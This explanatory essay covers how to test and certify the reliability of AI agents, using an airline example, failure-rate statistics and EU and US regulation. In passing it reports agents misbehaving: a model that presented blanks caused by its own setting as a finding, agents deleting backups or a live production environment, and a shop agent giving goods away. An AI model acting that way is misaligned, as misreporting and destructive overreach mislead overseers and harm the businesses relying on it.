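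In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), reviewers scored the models' results against the criteria that Epoch applies to its employees. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. The paper warns against reading this as 65% of the way to automation. Epoch would have rejected or sent back every result if a person had submitted it, and somebody would have had to find and fix each mistake. The models may also have met mainly the easier criteria.

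In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a small experiment on other models. It set their text limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented these blanks as an important finding about what the models could do. The conclusion was wrong, but a program could not have caught the error because the code ran and the report was complete.

Newer models had improved by November. In Hong's follow-up, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, a gap of 17 points, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would, but none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. In research work, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which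 suggests that agents may grade each other's work unreliably.

The headline result makes the models look less capable than they are because of how Epoch chose the tasks. Before publishing the October results, Epoch removed a simple chart-making task that Fable 5.1 usually completed acceptably on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If Epoch removes every task that models can do, they will fail all the remaining tasks, however much they improve. The average score and the list of removed tasks are therefore better signs of progress than the number of tasks passed.

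Epoch's test also covers only one small research organisation, whose staff set the standard. Each task was attempted once, so the test can't show whether a model would produce the same quality twice. It is good evidence that a high benchmark score doesn't yet mean a model's work can go unreviewed, at least in research and design. It is weaker evidence about routine jobs such as rebooking flights, where a correct database is most of what the customer wants.

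### The case for benchmarks

Benchmark makers can fairly answer that the alternatives are worse. Hong and colleagues admit that grading real work takes more effort than running a standard benchmark. *One Success Isn't Reliability* reports results for 14 models from about 142,000 runs. At five minutes each, a person would need nearly 12,000 hours to judge them, or about six years of full-time work. Without automatic grading, the repeated runs needed to tell agent A from agent B would be impractical.

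Benchmarks also test every agent in the same situation. An airline can't learn much by comparing companies' accounts of successful pilot projects, because the customers, tools and standards all differ. But benchmark scores are comparable only if testers keep the settings fixed. The Decoder reports an Epoch AI comparison in which the same model scored between 74% and 80% on science questions, depending on the testing software's settings. On SWE-bench Verified, changing only the scaffold, the software that runs the model as an agent, could move a score by 11 percentage points. The scores two companies announce for their own models may therefore differ by that much for reasons unrelated to the models.

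Outsiders can inspect a public benchmark, so its makers can repair it, which is the strongest point in their favour. Zhu and colleagues used their checklist to improve CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, and cut its overestimate of agents' abilities by 33 percentage points. Looking for odd results also helps. If every agent fails an easy task, the task may be impossible, and if agents succeed only on the hard ones, there may be a shortcut. Stanford AI Lab's *Fantastic Bugs* describes a statistical method that flags questions with unusual patterns of right and wrong answers. A language model screens the flagged questions before experts read them. Across nine benchmarks, up to 84% of the top-ranked questions were flawed. Sanmi Koyejo, one of the researchers, calls benchmarks "a real public good" but wants much closer scrutiny of how people build them (Stanford HAI's *Squashing Fantastic Bugs*).

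Benchmark repair has limits because the statistical method was designed for sets of questions, and patterns of answers can't reveal a requirement that nobody wrote down. A benchmark can also become less useful when developers train models on it. Microsoft uses ThinkingBox for both training and testing, and training on it raised the open model Qwen3.8-27B's score from 51.7% to 60.8%, above GPT-6 Astra's 58.3%. The trained model may be better at business tasks, but its score no longer shows how it would perform in an unfamiliar office.

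The method may be more useful to the airline than the scores. Microsoft has published the ThinkingBox software separately from its 507 tasks, so a company can supply its own tools, records and checks. The airline could load its real fare rules and copies of past requests, including awkward ones, and record the correct final state of the database for each. It would then have to decide what its customers would accept, since it can't get that from any public benchmark.

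## How much testing would show that serious failures are rare

Suppose the airline builds such a test from its own past requests, and its agent passes every case. How much this proves depends on the number of cases. If an agent causes a serious failure in a share q of independent runs, its chance of completing n runs without one is (1 − q)^n. The airline can rule out a failure rate of q with 95% confidence if an agent that bad would have had at most a 5% chance of such a clean record:

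(1 − q)^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − q) ≈ 3/q.

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free runs needed | Time to receive that many requests at 500 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | under two hours |
| 1% | 299 | about 14 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 6 days |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 2 months |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | 20 months |

These figures are minimums, because a single failure raises the requirement from 3/q runs to about 4.7/q. An agent also has to be much better than the target to have a good chance of passing. If the target is one failure in 100,000 runs and the agent's true rate is one in a million, the agent has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 300,000 runs.

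Comparing two agents can take far fewer runs than measuring a low failure rate precisely. Agent C cancelled a group booking once in 2,000 requests, and agent D once in 100,000. About 6,000 runs without a failure would rule out C's failure rate, and D would achieve this 94% of the time. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that estimating a failure rate of 0.001%, which is D's rate, with a standard error of a tenth of that rate takes about 10 million runs.

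### Repeating the same tasks

Agent evaluations usually run each task five or six times. If an agent succeeds in all six runs, we can be 95% confident only that it fails that task less than 39% of the time. With five successes in five runs, that limit rises to 45%.

Adding up the runs across tasks doesn't solve the problem. METR's 228 tasks, with six runs each, make 1,368 runs. If all of them succeeded and were independent, they would rule out a failure rate above 0.2%. But in METR's data, most sets of repeated runs either all succeed or all fail, so later runs mostly repeat the result of the first. If an agent always passes or always fails a given task, the 1,368 runs provide only 228 independent observations, which rule out only failure rates above 1.3%. By the same reasoning, an agent that passed all 26 error-free airline tasks in τ-bench could still fail on up to 11% of similar requests,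 however many times it repeated those tasks.

Failures can also depend on small details. Kim and colleagues generated about 100,000 versions of each of several school maths problems by changing the names and numbers. In one problem about coloured balls, about 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures came from versions in which the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. A tester who left out that fraction would have missed most of the failures.

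This is one reason METR does not publish a 99% time horizon. METR estimates that it would need about 300 highly diverse tasks for each range of task lengths, which matches the 299 in the table and is more than its whole suite contains. METR adds that the very short tasks it would need are harder to design and to time reliably with people. The scoring would also need an error rate far below 1%. If broken tasks held every model's score at 98%, every model's estimated 99% horizon would be zero.

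### Aircraft software and self-driving cars

Engineers reached similar limits with aircraft. The size of a fleet justifies aviation's target of less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) note in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even at that rate, 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure.

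Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. One copy would run for an average of 1.1 million years before its first failure, and 10,000 copies running side by side would take 114 years.

Fixing faults as they appear doesn't shorten the testing enough, because the most frequent faults appear first and the rare ones remain. In one set of test data that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, the average time between failures became 3.7 times as long between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the total testing time became 12 times as long. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of operation.

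*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), from the research organisation RAND, applies the same arithmetic to self-driving cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to do this. If the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, the same fleet would have to drive 11 billion miles, which would take about 500 years, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

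Young (2020), in *Automated Driving System Safety*, disputes the estimates of billions of miles, which rely on a Gaussian distribution, and concludes from crash data that millions are usually enough. However, the 275 million figure doesn't use that distribution. Human drivers would average only 0.05 deaths in five million miles, so driving that far without a death would provide very little evidence about a fleet's fatality rate.

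The airline has an easier problem than the aircraft engineers because its agent receives 500 requests a day, while a flight computer receives ten inputs a second. Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly but can be tested quickly. With one input a month and a tenth of a second per test, their million years of testing falls to 16 days. The airline can also test many copies of its agent at once. If a test conversation takes five minutes, 100 copies can finish 300,000 of them in about ten days. Microsoft's business-task test already involved about 142,000 runs.

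Littlewood and Strigini (2011) point out in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that once simulation lets testers run enough cases, confidence depends on whether the simulation and the grader are right. If the airline's grader never checks for leaked passport numbers, 300,000 clean runs provide no evidence about leaks. Testers have therefore looked for ways to learn more from fewer, better-chosen runs.

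### Extrapolating from the worst cases

A request that has never caused a failure may still have a small chance of causing one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) define a request's *elicitation probability* as the chance that it produces a particular bad behaviour. They estimate this probability for each request in a small test, then use the ten highest values to forecast the highest value among many more requests.

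The forecast relies on a pattern from the statistics of extreme values. Let p be the elicitation probability that only one request in n exceeds. Each time n grows tenfold, −ln(p) shrinks by a roughly constant factor. Suppose one airline request in 100 has at least a 0.1% chance of ending in a wrong cancellation, and one in 1,000 has at least a 1% chance. Over that tenfold increase in n, −ln(p) falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. If it keeps falling by a third at each step, one request in 10,000 will have at least a 4.6% chance, and one in 100,000 at least a 13% chance.

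Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast the worst case among 90,000. For misuse, such as obtaining instructions for making dangerous chemicals, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Forecasts this accurate are good enough to warn a developer that a problem is coming, but not to certify a failure rate.

The method assumes that the test requests come from the same population as the real ones, and that the pattern continues beyond the data. Jones and colleagues checked the second assumption only up to a thousandfold increase in requests. Most of their experiments also used behaviours whose probability they could read directly from the model's output, such as a specific sentence or a multiple-choice answer. An agent's failure may depend on thirty actions and the replies of several tools, so testers would have to run each request many times to estimate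 its probability. A thousand requests with 100 runs each make 100,000 runs, so the airline would need fewer requests but not many fewer runs.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses *importance sampling* to reduce the number of samples needed to measure each request. For harmful text, its estimates from 1,000 samples closely matched most of the estimates from 10,000. Importance sampling is also the main way to turn a search for failures into an estimate of how common they are.

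### Searching where failures are likely

Testers who look for failures deliberately will find more of them, but a failure found this way has no obvious frequency. As *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) puts it, "finding one failure is not the same as estimating its probability". Importance sampling corrects for the search. If the tester picks a case with probability Q, and it occurs in real use with probability P, each failure counts as P/Q of a failure:

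estimated failure rate = the average of (1 if the run failed, otherwise 0) × P/Q.

If group bookings make up one request in 1,000 but half of the test, each failure on a group booking should count as 1/500 of a failure in the overall rate. If the agent can wrongly cancel a group booking only while handling a request about one, the airline can test those requests alone. A failure rate below 1% on them means a rate below one in 100,000 overall, so the airline needs 299 group-booking runs without a failure instead of 300,000 runs across all requests.

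Kim and colleagues automated the search for failures. Their method tests random versions of a maths problem, records which numbers and names appear in the failures, and draws those more often in the next round. In the best case, it needed 1/156 as many runs as random testing. It also showed differences between models that all looked nearly perfect. On one problem, with a majority vote over 16 answers, Qwen2.5-Math failed on 0.061% of versions and gpt-oss-20b on 0.025%.

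However, the search can't improve until it has found a failure. Kim and colleagues left out combinations of model and problem in which failures were too rare, and the rates they measured were mostly between 0.01% and 0.1%, well above the 0.001% in their title. Their problems also had exact answers and only a few parts that could be changed, unlike customer conversations.

A search can also cover the wrong cases. Suppose the agent sometimes cancels a group booking while handling an ordinary request because the two reference numbers are similar. A test of group requests would never find this. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this problem *under-coverage*. If the search rarely visits some of the cases that fail in real use, P/Q becomes very large for those cases, and the estimate can vary widely or collapse. An estimate that misses a type of failure is dangerous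 because it looks reassuringly low.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that samples from the original model, without a separate search distribution. It starts many outputs and repeatedly shifts the remaining effort to the partial outputs that look most likely to fail. A similar method might work for partly finished agent runs, but this one uses signals from inside the model, which a company that rents a model usually can't see.

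### Injecting faults

Some failures happen only after something else goes wrong, and testers can cause that first problem deliberately. If the booking system times out during one request in 1,000, and the agent does serious harm after fewer than 1% of timeouts, then timeouts cause serious harm in fewer than one request in 100,000. The airline can test whether the agent stays below that 1% limit with 299 injected timeouts. Pan and colleagues recommend the same approach for corrupted memory, malicious web pages and tools that return wrong values.

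This covers only the faults that testers think of, and it requires a good estimate of how often each fault occurs in service. Success under severe conditions also doesn't guarantee success under mild ones. An engineer who loads a bridge with twice its normal traffic learns something about every lighter load. Littlewood and Strigini explain that software usually lacks this continuity, because its failures come from particular combinations of events rather than from too much of one kind of stress. For example, an agent that copes with a complete outage may still issue a second refund when the first confirmation arrives late.

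### Adding earlier evidence

No airline starts out knowing nothing about its agent. It may know that the developer's earlier agents worked well or that similar companies use the same one. A Bayesian argument combines such evidence with the test results. In the simplest version of Littlewood and Strigini's formula, the earlier evidence counts as b failure-free runs. After n clean test runs, the chance that the next m runs are also free of serious failures is

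(b + n) / (b + n + m).

With no earlier evidence, b is 0, so 3,000 clean runs give an even chance that the next 3,000 will also be clean. The airline handles about 15,000 requests a month. To be 95% sure of a month without a serious failure, it would need b + n to be 285,000. If it tests only 3,000 requests, nearly 99% of that total has to come from what it believed beforehand.

A good track record rarely supports such a strong belief. If ten earlier agents from the same developer all met the target, and the airline knew nothing else, Littlewood and Strigini's reasoning gives the next one an 11 in 12 chance of meeting it. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a mailing list for safety engineers, describes later work that applied the Bayesian approach to Kalra and Paddock's problem. The post calls this approach more realistic, since nobody develops a car without taking precautions, but it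 reports that strong claims are still hard to prove and depend heavily on how confident people were before the cars drove.

### Releasing in stages

Kalra and Paddock suggested pilot studies, with rules that change as evidence arrives. Much of the evidence about self-driving cars has since come this way. Quartz (2026) reports that Waymo's robotaxis had driven over 220 million miles by the end of March 2026, with 94% fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injury than human drivers. This is strong evidence about serious crashes on the mapped city roads where the cars drive. But it took years of carrying passengers to collect, and the total mileage is still below the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock said were needed for deaths alone.

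Common failures also become measurable long before serious ones. After 5.4 million miles in Atlanta, Waymo (2026) could show a statistically significant reduction, compared with human drivers, in crashes that caused injuries or set off an airbag. Human drivers would have had only about 1.2 crashes with serious or fatal injuries over that distance, so even an average driver would have had a 30% chance of avoiding them entirely.

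The airline could let its agent handle a few requests a day and add more as its record grows. This staged release uses real customers and real software, so it avoids many of the doubts about simulation, but customers suffer the failures. An agent with a failure rate of q will cause about three serious failures, on average, in the 3/q requests needed to rule that rate out. Staged release therefore makes sense only if the airline can tolerate those failures and will notice them, since a wrong cancellation that nobody reports would be counted as a success.

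### After a model update

The results of all these methods apply only to the version of the agent that was tested. Littlewood and Strigini warned that even a small repair can introduce a new fault, and that the possible damage has no upper limit. The only way they saw to regain high confidence was to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure. Replacing an agent's language model is a much bigger change than a repair. Pan and colleagues say that changes to the prompt, tools or workflow can also invalidate earlier evidence, and that developers should retest whatever the change affects.

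GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 came out four months apart. An airline that switched models that often would handle about 60,000 requests with each, enough at best to rule out a failure rate above one in 20,000. It would never collect enough evidence in service to rule out a rate above one in 100,000. It could keep an older model for longer, but it would miss the improvements in the new one.

A model update affects the methods differently. The airline can rerun its simulated requests and injected faults on the new model, which takes only computing time. It has to repeat any search for failures, because different models fail on different inputs. For example, gpt-oss-20b had trouble with the fraction 2/7, while most of Qwen2.5-Math's failures on another problem occurred when a recipe used a single cup of water. Forecasts need new measurements. A record from staged release still counts as prior evidence,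 but it is weaker evidence because it comes from a related agent rather than the updated one.

### Proving reliability or limiting harm

Butler and Finelli concluded that statistical testing cannot show that life-critical software is extremely reliable. Engineers would have to lower the requirement or accept that they can't measure whether the software meets it. Littlewood and Strigini largely agree, but they reject a single fixed limit on the reliability that testing can show for all software. Testing can support stronger claims about a protection system with a few lines of code than about an air-traffic network, and the limit rises as testing gets cheaper.

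Others answer that a system doesn't need an extremely low failure rate if its failures do little harm. When the RAND report appeared, the safety engineer Peter Bishop replied that seat belts and airbags would still stop most crashes in driverless cars from killing people. His *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle* (2016) therefore proposed testing the crash rate, which would take 100 cars about a year at 10,000 miles each. The proposal assumes that driverless cars' crashes are no deadlier than those of human drivers.

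The airline can apply the same idea by having its booking software refuse to cancel a group booking until a member of staff approves. If the worst remaining failure is a wrong flight that costs $50 to correct, 299 clean runs show that such failures cost less than 50 cents per request on average. The claim that disasters are rare then depends on the approval rule, a short program that engineers can check thoroughly.

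For most business agents this is the better approach, because it needs hundreds of runs instead of hundreds of thousands, and the approval rule stays in place when the model changes. But the limit has to be outside the agent's control. PocketOS's backups didn't protect it, because its agent could delete them. The airline also has to limit the total harm, since an update that causes a $50 mistake on every request would cost $25,000 a day, which is more than it would lose on a single group booking.

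Some harms have no such limit. Once the agent has sent a passport number to a stranger, the airline cannot get it back. The airline can keep passport numbers where the agent can't read them, but if the agent must use them to do its job, the airline still needs evidence that leaks are rare.

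## Whether existing law already covers agent reliability

If the airline buys its agent from another company, it may hope that the law requires the seller to produce this evidence. The closest thing to such a law is the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024 and puts most of its duties on the providers of *high-risk* systems. A system can be high-risk because its provider intends it for one of the eight sensitive areas in Annex III, such as education, hiring or credit, or because it is part of a product already regulated by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as a medical device.

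### What the Act requires of high-risk systems

Article 15, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires a high-risk system to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently in those respects throughout its lifecycle. The provider must declare the accuracy levels and the metrics behind them in the instructions for use. The system must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults within it or its surroundings, for example through backups and fail-safe plans. If the system keeps learning after release, the provider must limit the risk that biased outputs influence its later behaviour.

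Article 15 contains no figures. It requires the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, and Article 9, on risk management, leaves the choice of figures to the provider. The European Commission's *Article 9* requires tests to ensure that the system performs consistently for its intended purpose and to use "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit that purpose. A provider therefore can't run the tests first and then pick the metric that looks best. The provider must also judge whether the remaining risks to health, safety and fundamental rights are acceptable.

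Three other articles matter to someone who runs an agent. Article 13 requires the instructions to state the system's expected robustness as well as its accuracy, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could reduce either. Article 14 requires human oversight, including a way to stop the system safely. Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents, such as a death, serious damage to property or a breach of fundamental-rights law. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, providers have 15 days to report an incident, 10 if someone may have died, and 2 for a widespread infringement.

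### Later dates and missing standards

Most of these duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force six days earlier. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems (Annex III) and 2 August 2028 for systems under Annex I. *Article 73* on artificialintelligenceact.eu still lists 2 August 2026 as the start of incident reporting, although that duty covers only high-risk systems.

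One reason for the delay was that the technical standards weren't ready. A *harmonised standard* turns the Act's general wording into detailed requirements, and authorities presume that a system which follows one complies with the law. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC in May 2023 to deliver the standards by April 2025, but they missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025.

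The two bodies then shortened their approval process. Under the procedure in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a draft that does well in its public enquiry can skip the formal vote, and the comments it received are deferred to the next version. The two bodies call this exceptional and temporary.

By October 2026 they had delivered one harmonised standard, EN 18286, which became applicable on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert. BSI's *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026) explains that the standard covers quality management under Article 17, so it deals with how a provider organises its work. A provider could comply with it fully and still sell an agent that fails one request in five.

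Standards for accuracy and robustness are much further behind. In May 2025, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page from the German standards body, listed accuracy and robustness together as Part 2 of a planned standard. By July 2026, Part 2 was about transparency, and the list of major standards in Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), from Luxembourg, had no part for accuracy or robustness. DIN opened projects for separate accuracy and robustness parts on 4 August 2026. Three days later, it published the draft on human oversight for public enquiry.

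StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* says the accuracy part will contain terminology, requirements and guidance for every sector. Such a general document is unlikely to specify how many wrong refunds are too many for an airline. The more specific measurement standards on Luxembourg's list cover computer vision, language processing, classification and recommendation, and no title on the list mentions agents.

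Outsiders also have trouble following the work. *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 2026) reports that the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, raised this with the Commission on 27 November.

### The case that the Act is enough

The Act does not define "agent". In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) consider this deliberate, because the legislature wanted a definition that would survive changes in technology. The Act covers any machine-based system that works with some autonomy, infers from its input what to produce, and can influence physical or virtual environments. An agent that looks up a fare and changes a booking clearly meets these criteria.

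On this view, the standards can supply whatever detail agents need. The draft on risk management already requires providers to take a system's autonomy and adaptiveness into account. The draft on cybersecurity must address where a system enforces an agent's permissions. Nannini and colleagues want them enforced outside the language model, like the airline's approval rule for group cancellations. They know the standards process well, and StandICT.eu lists one of them, Enrico Panai, as a convenor for the accuracy standard, which also gives him a stake in its success.

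The Act's wording allows many of the measures that researchers have proposed, so Parliament wouldn't have to amend it. A standard could define consistency by pass^k, test robustness by injecting faults, and set a probabilistic threshold for harmful changes. If the threshold were fewer than one unauthorised cancellation in 10,000 requests, with 95% confidence, the provider would need about 30,000 test runs without an unauthorised cancellation.

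There is also good reason to keep formulas out of legislation, which is harder to correct than a preprint. Rabanser and colleagues corrected their formula for outcome consistency within about four months of the first preprint. If the EU had put the first version into a statute, providers might still have to use it.

However, the word "consistently" may be too narrow to support this argument. Article 15 requires consistent performance "in those respects", meaning accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, over the system's lifecycle. This wording would be a problem for the bank's credit rule, whose error rate rose as its customers changed, but not for Agent B, which has an 80% chance of completing any request. Agent B's accuracy stays at 80% from January to December, even though two customers with the same request may get different answers on the same day. Article 9's phrase, "perform consistently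 for their intended purpose", could more easily be read to cover repeated runs. Until a standard or a court settles the matter, a provider can choose the reading that is cheaper to test.

When Nannini and colleagues wrote in April 2026, the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specific to agents. They conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways its provider can't trace. For instance, an agent with memory might start to treat similar customers differently without anyone having changed its code. The Act requires a new assessment after a *substantial modification*, roughly an unplanned change that affects compliance, and a provider that can't trace the drift can't tell whether one has occurred. The Act may simply be keeping an unreliable kind of agent out of high-risk work, so the difficulty of complying is hardly evidence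 that it ignores agents.

### The case that it falls short

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before companies used agents widely. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the Act's three performance concepts (accuracy, consistency and robustness) suit systems with a clear right answer, such as image classifiers and credit scorers. The paper contrasts these with an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance. That agent has to balance efficiency, fairness and local priorities, so there is no single correct allocation to measure its accuracy against. Consistency doesn't solve the problem, because testers usually measure it as variation in accuracy or robustness over time.

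Two of the three repeat the argument in *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (Gardhouse and Oueslati, 2026) and ask the standards bodies to explain how the requirements apply to open-ended work.

The housing example is convincing, but the difficulty it shows is not specific to agents. An ordinary program that ranks housing applicants and takes no actions has the same difficulty. Many agents also do have a baseline. An airline's fare rules determine whether a passenger may change her flight and how much she gets back, so a program can compare the final database with the correct one. The airline can measure accuracy this way, but accuracy leaves out most of what it needs to know. The objection applies fully to work like Epoch AI's research tasks, where experts had to judge each result.

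The same paper calls robustness the most promising of the three concepts, but finds the Act's version too narrow because it concentrates on technical faults and backups. In 2025, Anthropic let its model Claude run a small office shop, where it sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked. An improved version later lost over $1,000 at the *Wall Street Journal*'s offices and gave away a PlayStation. A backup server would not have prevented these failures because, as with the Mars lander, every component was working.

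Article 15 could still cover the shop on a generous reading, because it mentions errors that arise from a system's "interaction with natural persons". Gardhouse and colleagues accept that the robustness requirement might extend to failures among several interacting agents, but they think cases where an agent pursues its goal in unintended ways remain largely out of scope.

A more basic difficulty is the system's *intended purpose*, which helps decide whether it is high-risk and determines what the provider has to test. The airline's agent has a narrow purpose, but a general office agent might sort both invoices and job applications, and only sorting job applications is on the Annex III list.

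The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 would treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider clearly excludes high-risk uses in all the relevant material, including instructions and contracts. A disclaimer in the terms of service wouldn't be enough if the rest of the material showed that such uses were feasible and foreseeable. But the guidelines don't specify which tasks to include in a test, and an accuracy figure for "office work" would depend almost entirely on that choice.

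Oversight causes trouble for a different reason. A stop button helps if the system has a safe state to return to, but Gardhouse and Oueslati point out that an agent that places orders may already have done something irreversible. They report that Amazon's coding agent Kiro deleted a live production environment in December 2025 and set off a 13-hour regional outage. Stopping Kiro after the deletion would not have restored the environment.

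The Act also requires relatively little of the companies that use agents. Gardhouse and colleagues consider only two of these companies' duties relevant to performance, monitoring and keeping logs. Yet the companies choose an agent's tools and permissions. For example, Article 15 doesn't require the airline to add the approval rule for group cancellations to its booking software.

Gardhouse and colleagues think agents fit best under the Act's rules for developers of the most capable general-purpose models. Those rules are already in force, and a voluntary code of practice sets out how to comply with them. Under the code, developers should test models with tools and scaffolds, bring in outside evaluators and leave a safety margin. But the code is aimed at *systemic* risks, such as large cyberattacks or loss of human control, and not at errors like misreading a fare class.

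Model developers must also give the companies that build on their models a "good understanding" of what the models can and can't do. This could help an agent's provider a great deal, but the Act doesn't specify how much detail developers must give. Gardhouse and colleagues expect that a developer could comply by giving only general caveats.

The two camps disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Both think the Act applies to agents, and both want guidance that doesn't exist yet. They disagree mainly about how much the standards can fix. The optimists may turn out to be right, but their case depends on accuracy and robustness documents that were barely under way in August 2026.

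### Why an accuracy threshold is a value judgement

A finished standard could specify how providers should calculate a metric. Someone would still have to decide which metric to use and what score is good enough, and neither decision is purely technical.

Credit scoring, which is on the high-risk list, shows why. In the earlier example, the scorer that approved everybody was 91% accurate, while the one that cost far less per applicant was only 85% accurate. A regulator that required 90% accuracy would ban the useful scorer and allow the one that approves everybody. Choosing accuracy as the measure means treating a wrong refusal as equal to a wrong approval. A bank, a rejected applicant and a borrower who can't repay would probably each weigh those errors differently.

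With agents, the provider also decides what counts as an answer. Agent C completed 98% of requests correctly, compared with 90% for agent D, which scored lower mostly because it handed unclear requests to staff. Suppose the provider measures accuracy only on the requests that each agent settled itself. In 100,000 requests, C settled 99,000 and got 1,000 of them wrong, while D settled 90,200 and got 200 wrong.

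| Metric | Agent C | Agent D |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, as a share of all requests | 98.0% | 90.0% |
| Correct, as a share of requests the agent settled | 99.0% | 99.8% |

Article 9 requires a provider to choose its metrics before testing, and it could reasonably choose either of these. The first rewards an agent for attempting every task, while the second rewards it for stopping when it should. A 95% threshold would exclude D under the first metric but admit both agents under the second.

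An agent can also meet an accuracy threshold while failing some groups of users far more often than others. If 95% of customers write in English and the agent gets 99% of their requests right, it can get only 79% right for everyone else and still pass a 98% threshold. Article 13 requires providers to describe performance for specific groups "when appropriate", which leaves another judgement to the provider.

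The draft standard on risk management still leaves these choices to providers. It requires them to set objective criteria for acceptable risk, according to StandICT.eu's *prEN 18228 AI Risk Management (CEN/CENELEC JTC21)*. A limit of one wrong cancellation in 10,000 requests is objective because anyone with the data can check it, but so is a limit of one in 100. For most Annex III systems, the provider also carries out the assessment itself, so the company that sells the agent decides how much risk its customers' customers should accept. An authority can later disagree, but until the standards exist, it will have little to compare the provider's choice with.

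### What an airline agent's provider could declare

The provider of the airline's agent may not have to declare any accuracy figure. Under Nannini and colleagues' classification, a customer-service agent that answers queries and pays refunds must follow the Act's transparency rules, including telling people they are dealing with an AI. Data-protection law applies too. The agent becomes high-risk only if it also feeds into decisions about matters such as credit or insurance. Laws against misleading advertising cover any figure the provider chooses to publish, but they don't require it to publish one.

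If the airline let passengers pay in instalments and the agent assessed their creditworthiness, that would be an Annex III use, so the duties would apply from December 2027. The provider might then make declarations like the invented ones below, all of which could be true.

| Declaration | What the airline still wouldn't know |
|---|---|
| The agent gets 80% of test requests right | Whether it fails the same fifth every time, like agent A, or could fail any request, like agent B |
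| Accuracy varied by less than two points over a year | Whether two passengers with the same request get the same answer |
| Accuracy falls by only 2% when tools time out | How long the timeouts lasted, and whether any of them led to a second refund |
| Staff can stop the agent at any time | Which of its actions staff can still reverse |

The first row matters most to the airline, and Article 13 partly covers it. If the provider knows that its agent fails on travel certificates, it must disclose this as a circumstance that lowers accuracy. But a provider that runs each test once may never discover the pattern, and Article 15 doesn't mention repeated runs. The provider's technical file must contain its test reports, which would answer some of the airline's questions, but the file is for the authorities and the airline has no general right to read it.

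The declarations also wouldn't have to include how often the agent cancels a group booking that nobody can restore, which was the deciding figure in the choice between agents C and D. The Act's risk management requirements cover risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. A $20,000 loss to an airline normally affects none of these, so the provider could treat it as a commercial matter. The loss probably wouldn't be a reportable incident either. A leaked passport number is more likely to be one, because privacy is a fundamental right.

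This limit comes as much from the Act's aims as from its drafting. Legislators wanted to protect people from dangerous or unfair systems and mostly left businesses to protect themselves by contract. The airline can refuse to buy until the provider reports pass^5 and the rate of unauthorised changes on the airline's own test requests. A large airline may get these figures, but a small travel agency that rents the same agent probably has to accept the standard terms.

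### The United States and Singapore

No other government has set a binding reliability measure that the airline could use. In the United States, NIST's work on agents began with security. In January 2026, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked the public how to secure agents, and Rabanser and four colleagues used their reply to argue for reliability measures as well. The following month, the centre launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative to support industry-led standards, open protocols, and research on agents' security and identity. Such standards could help establish which agent changed a booking and whether it had permission, but they are voluntary, and verifying an agent's identity does not prevent it from misreading a fare.

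US state laws do bind companies, but they address much larger harms. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require similar frameworks and incident reports within 72 hours. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. To reach that sum, the airline's agent would have to cancel 50,000 group bookings, at $20,000 each, in a single incident. Neither law sets a success rate, a consistency score or a limit on side effects.

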